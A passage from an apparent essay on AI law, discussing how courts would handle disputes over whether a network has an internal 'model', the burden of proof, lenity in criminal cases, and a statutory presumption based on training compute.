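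The burden of proof resolves only doubts about facts. If the experts agree on every experiment but disagree about whether a detector-like state counts as a "model", the judge has to interpret the statute, and neither side can win by arguing that the other has not met its burden. In US criminal cases, courts may resolve a real ambiguity in the defendant's favour, which gives companies another reason to prefer vague statutory wording when a violation can lead to prison.

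Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by writing a presumption into the law. For example, a statute could treat any network trained with more than a certain amount of computation as having an internal model unless its developer proves otherwise. Courts could apply this rule easily, but hardly any developer could prove otherwise with current methods, so in practice courts would decide cases by the amount of computation.
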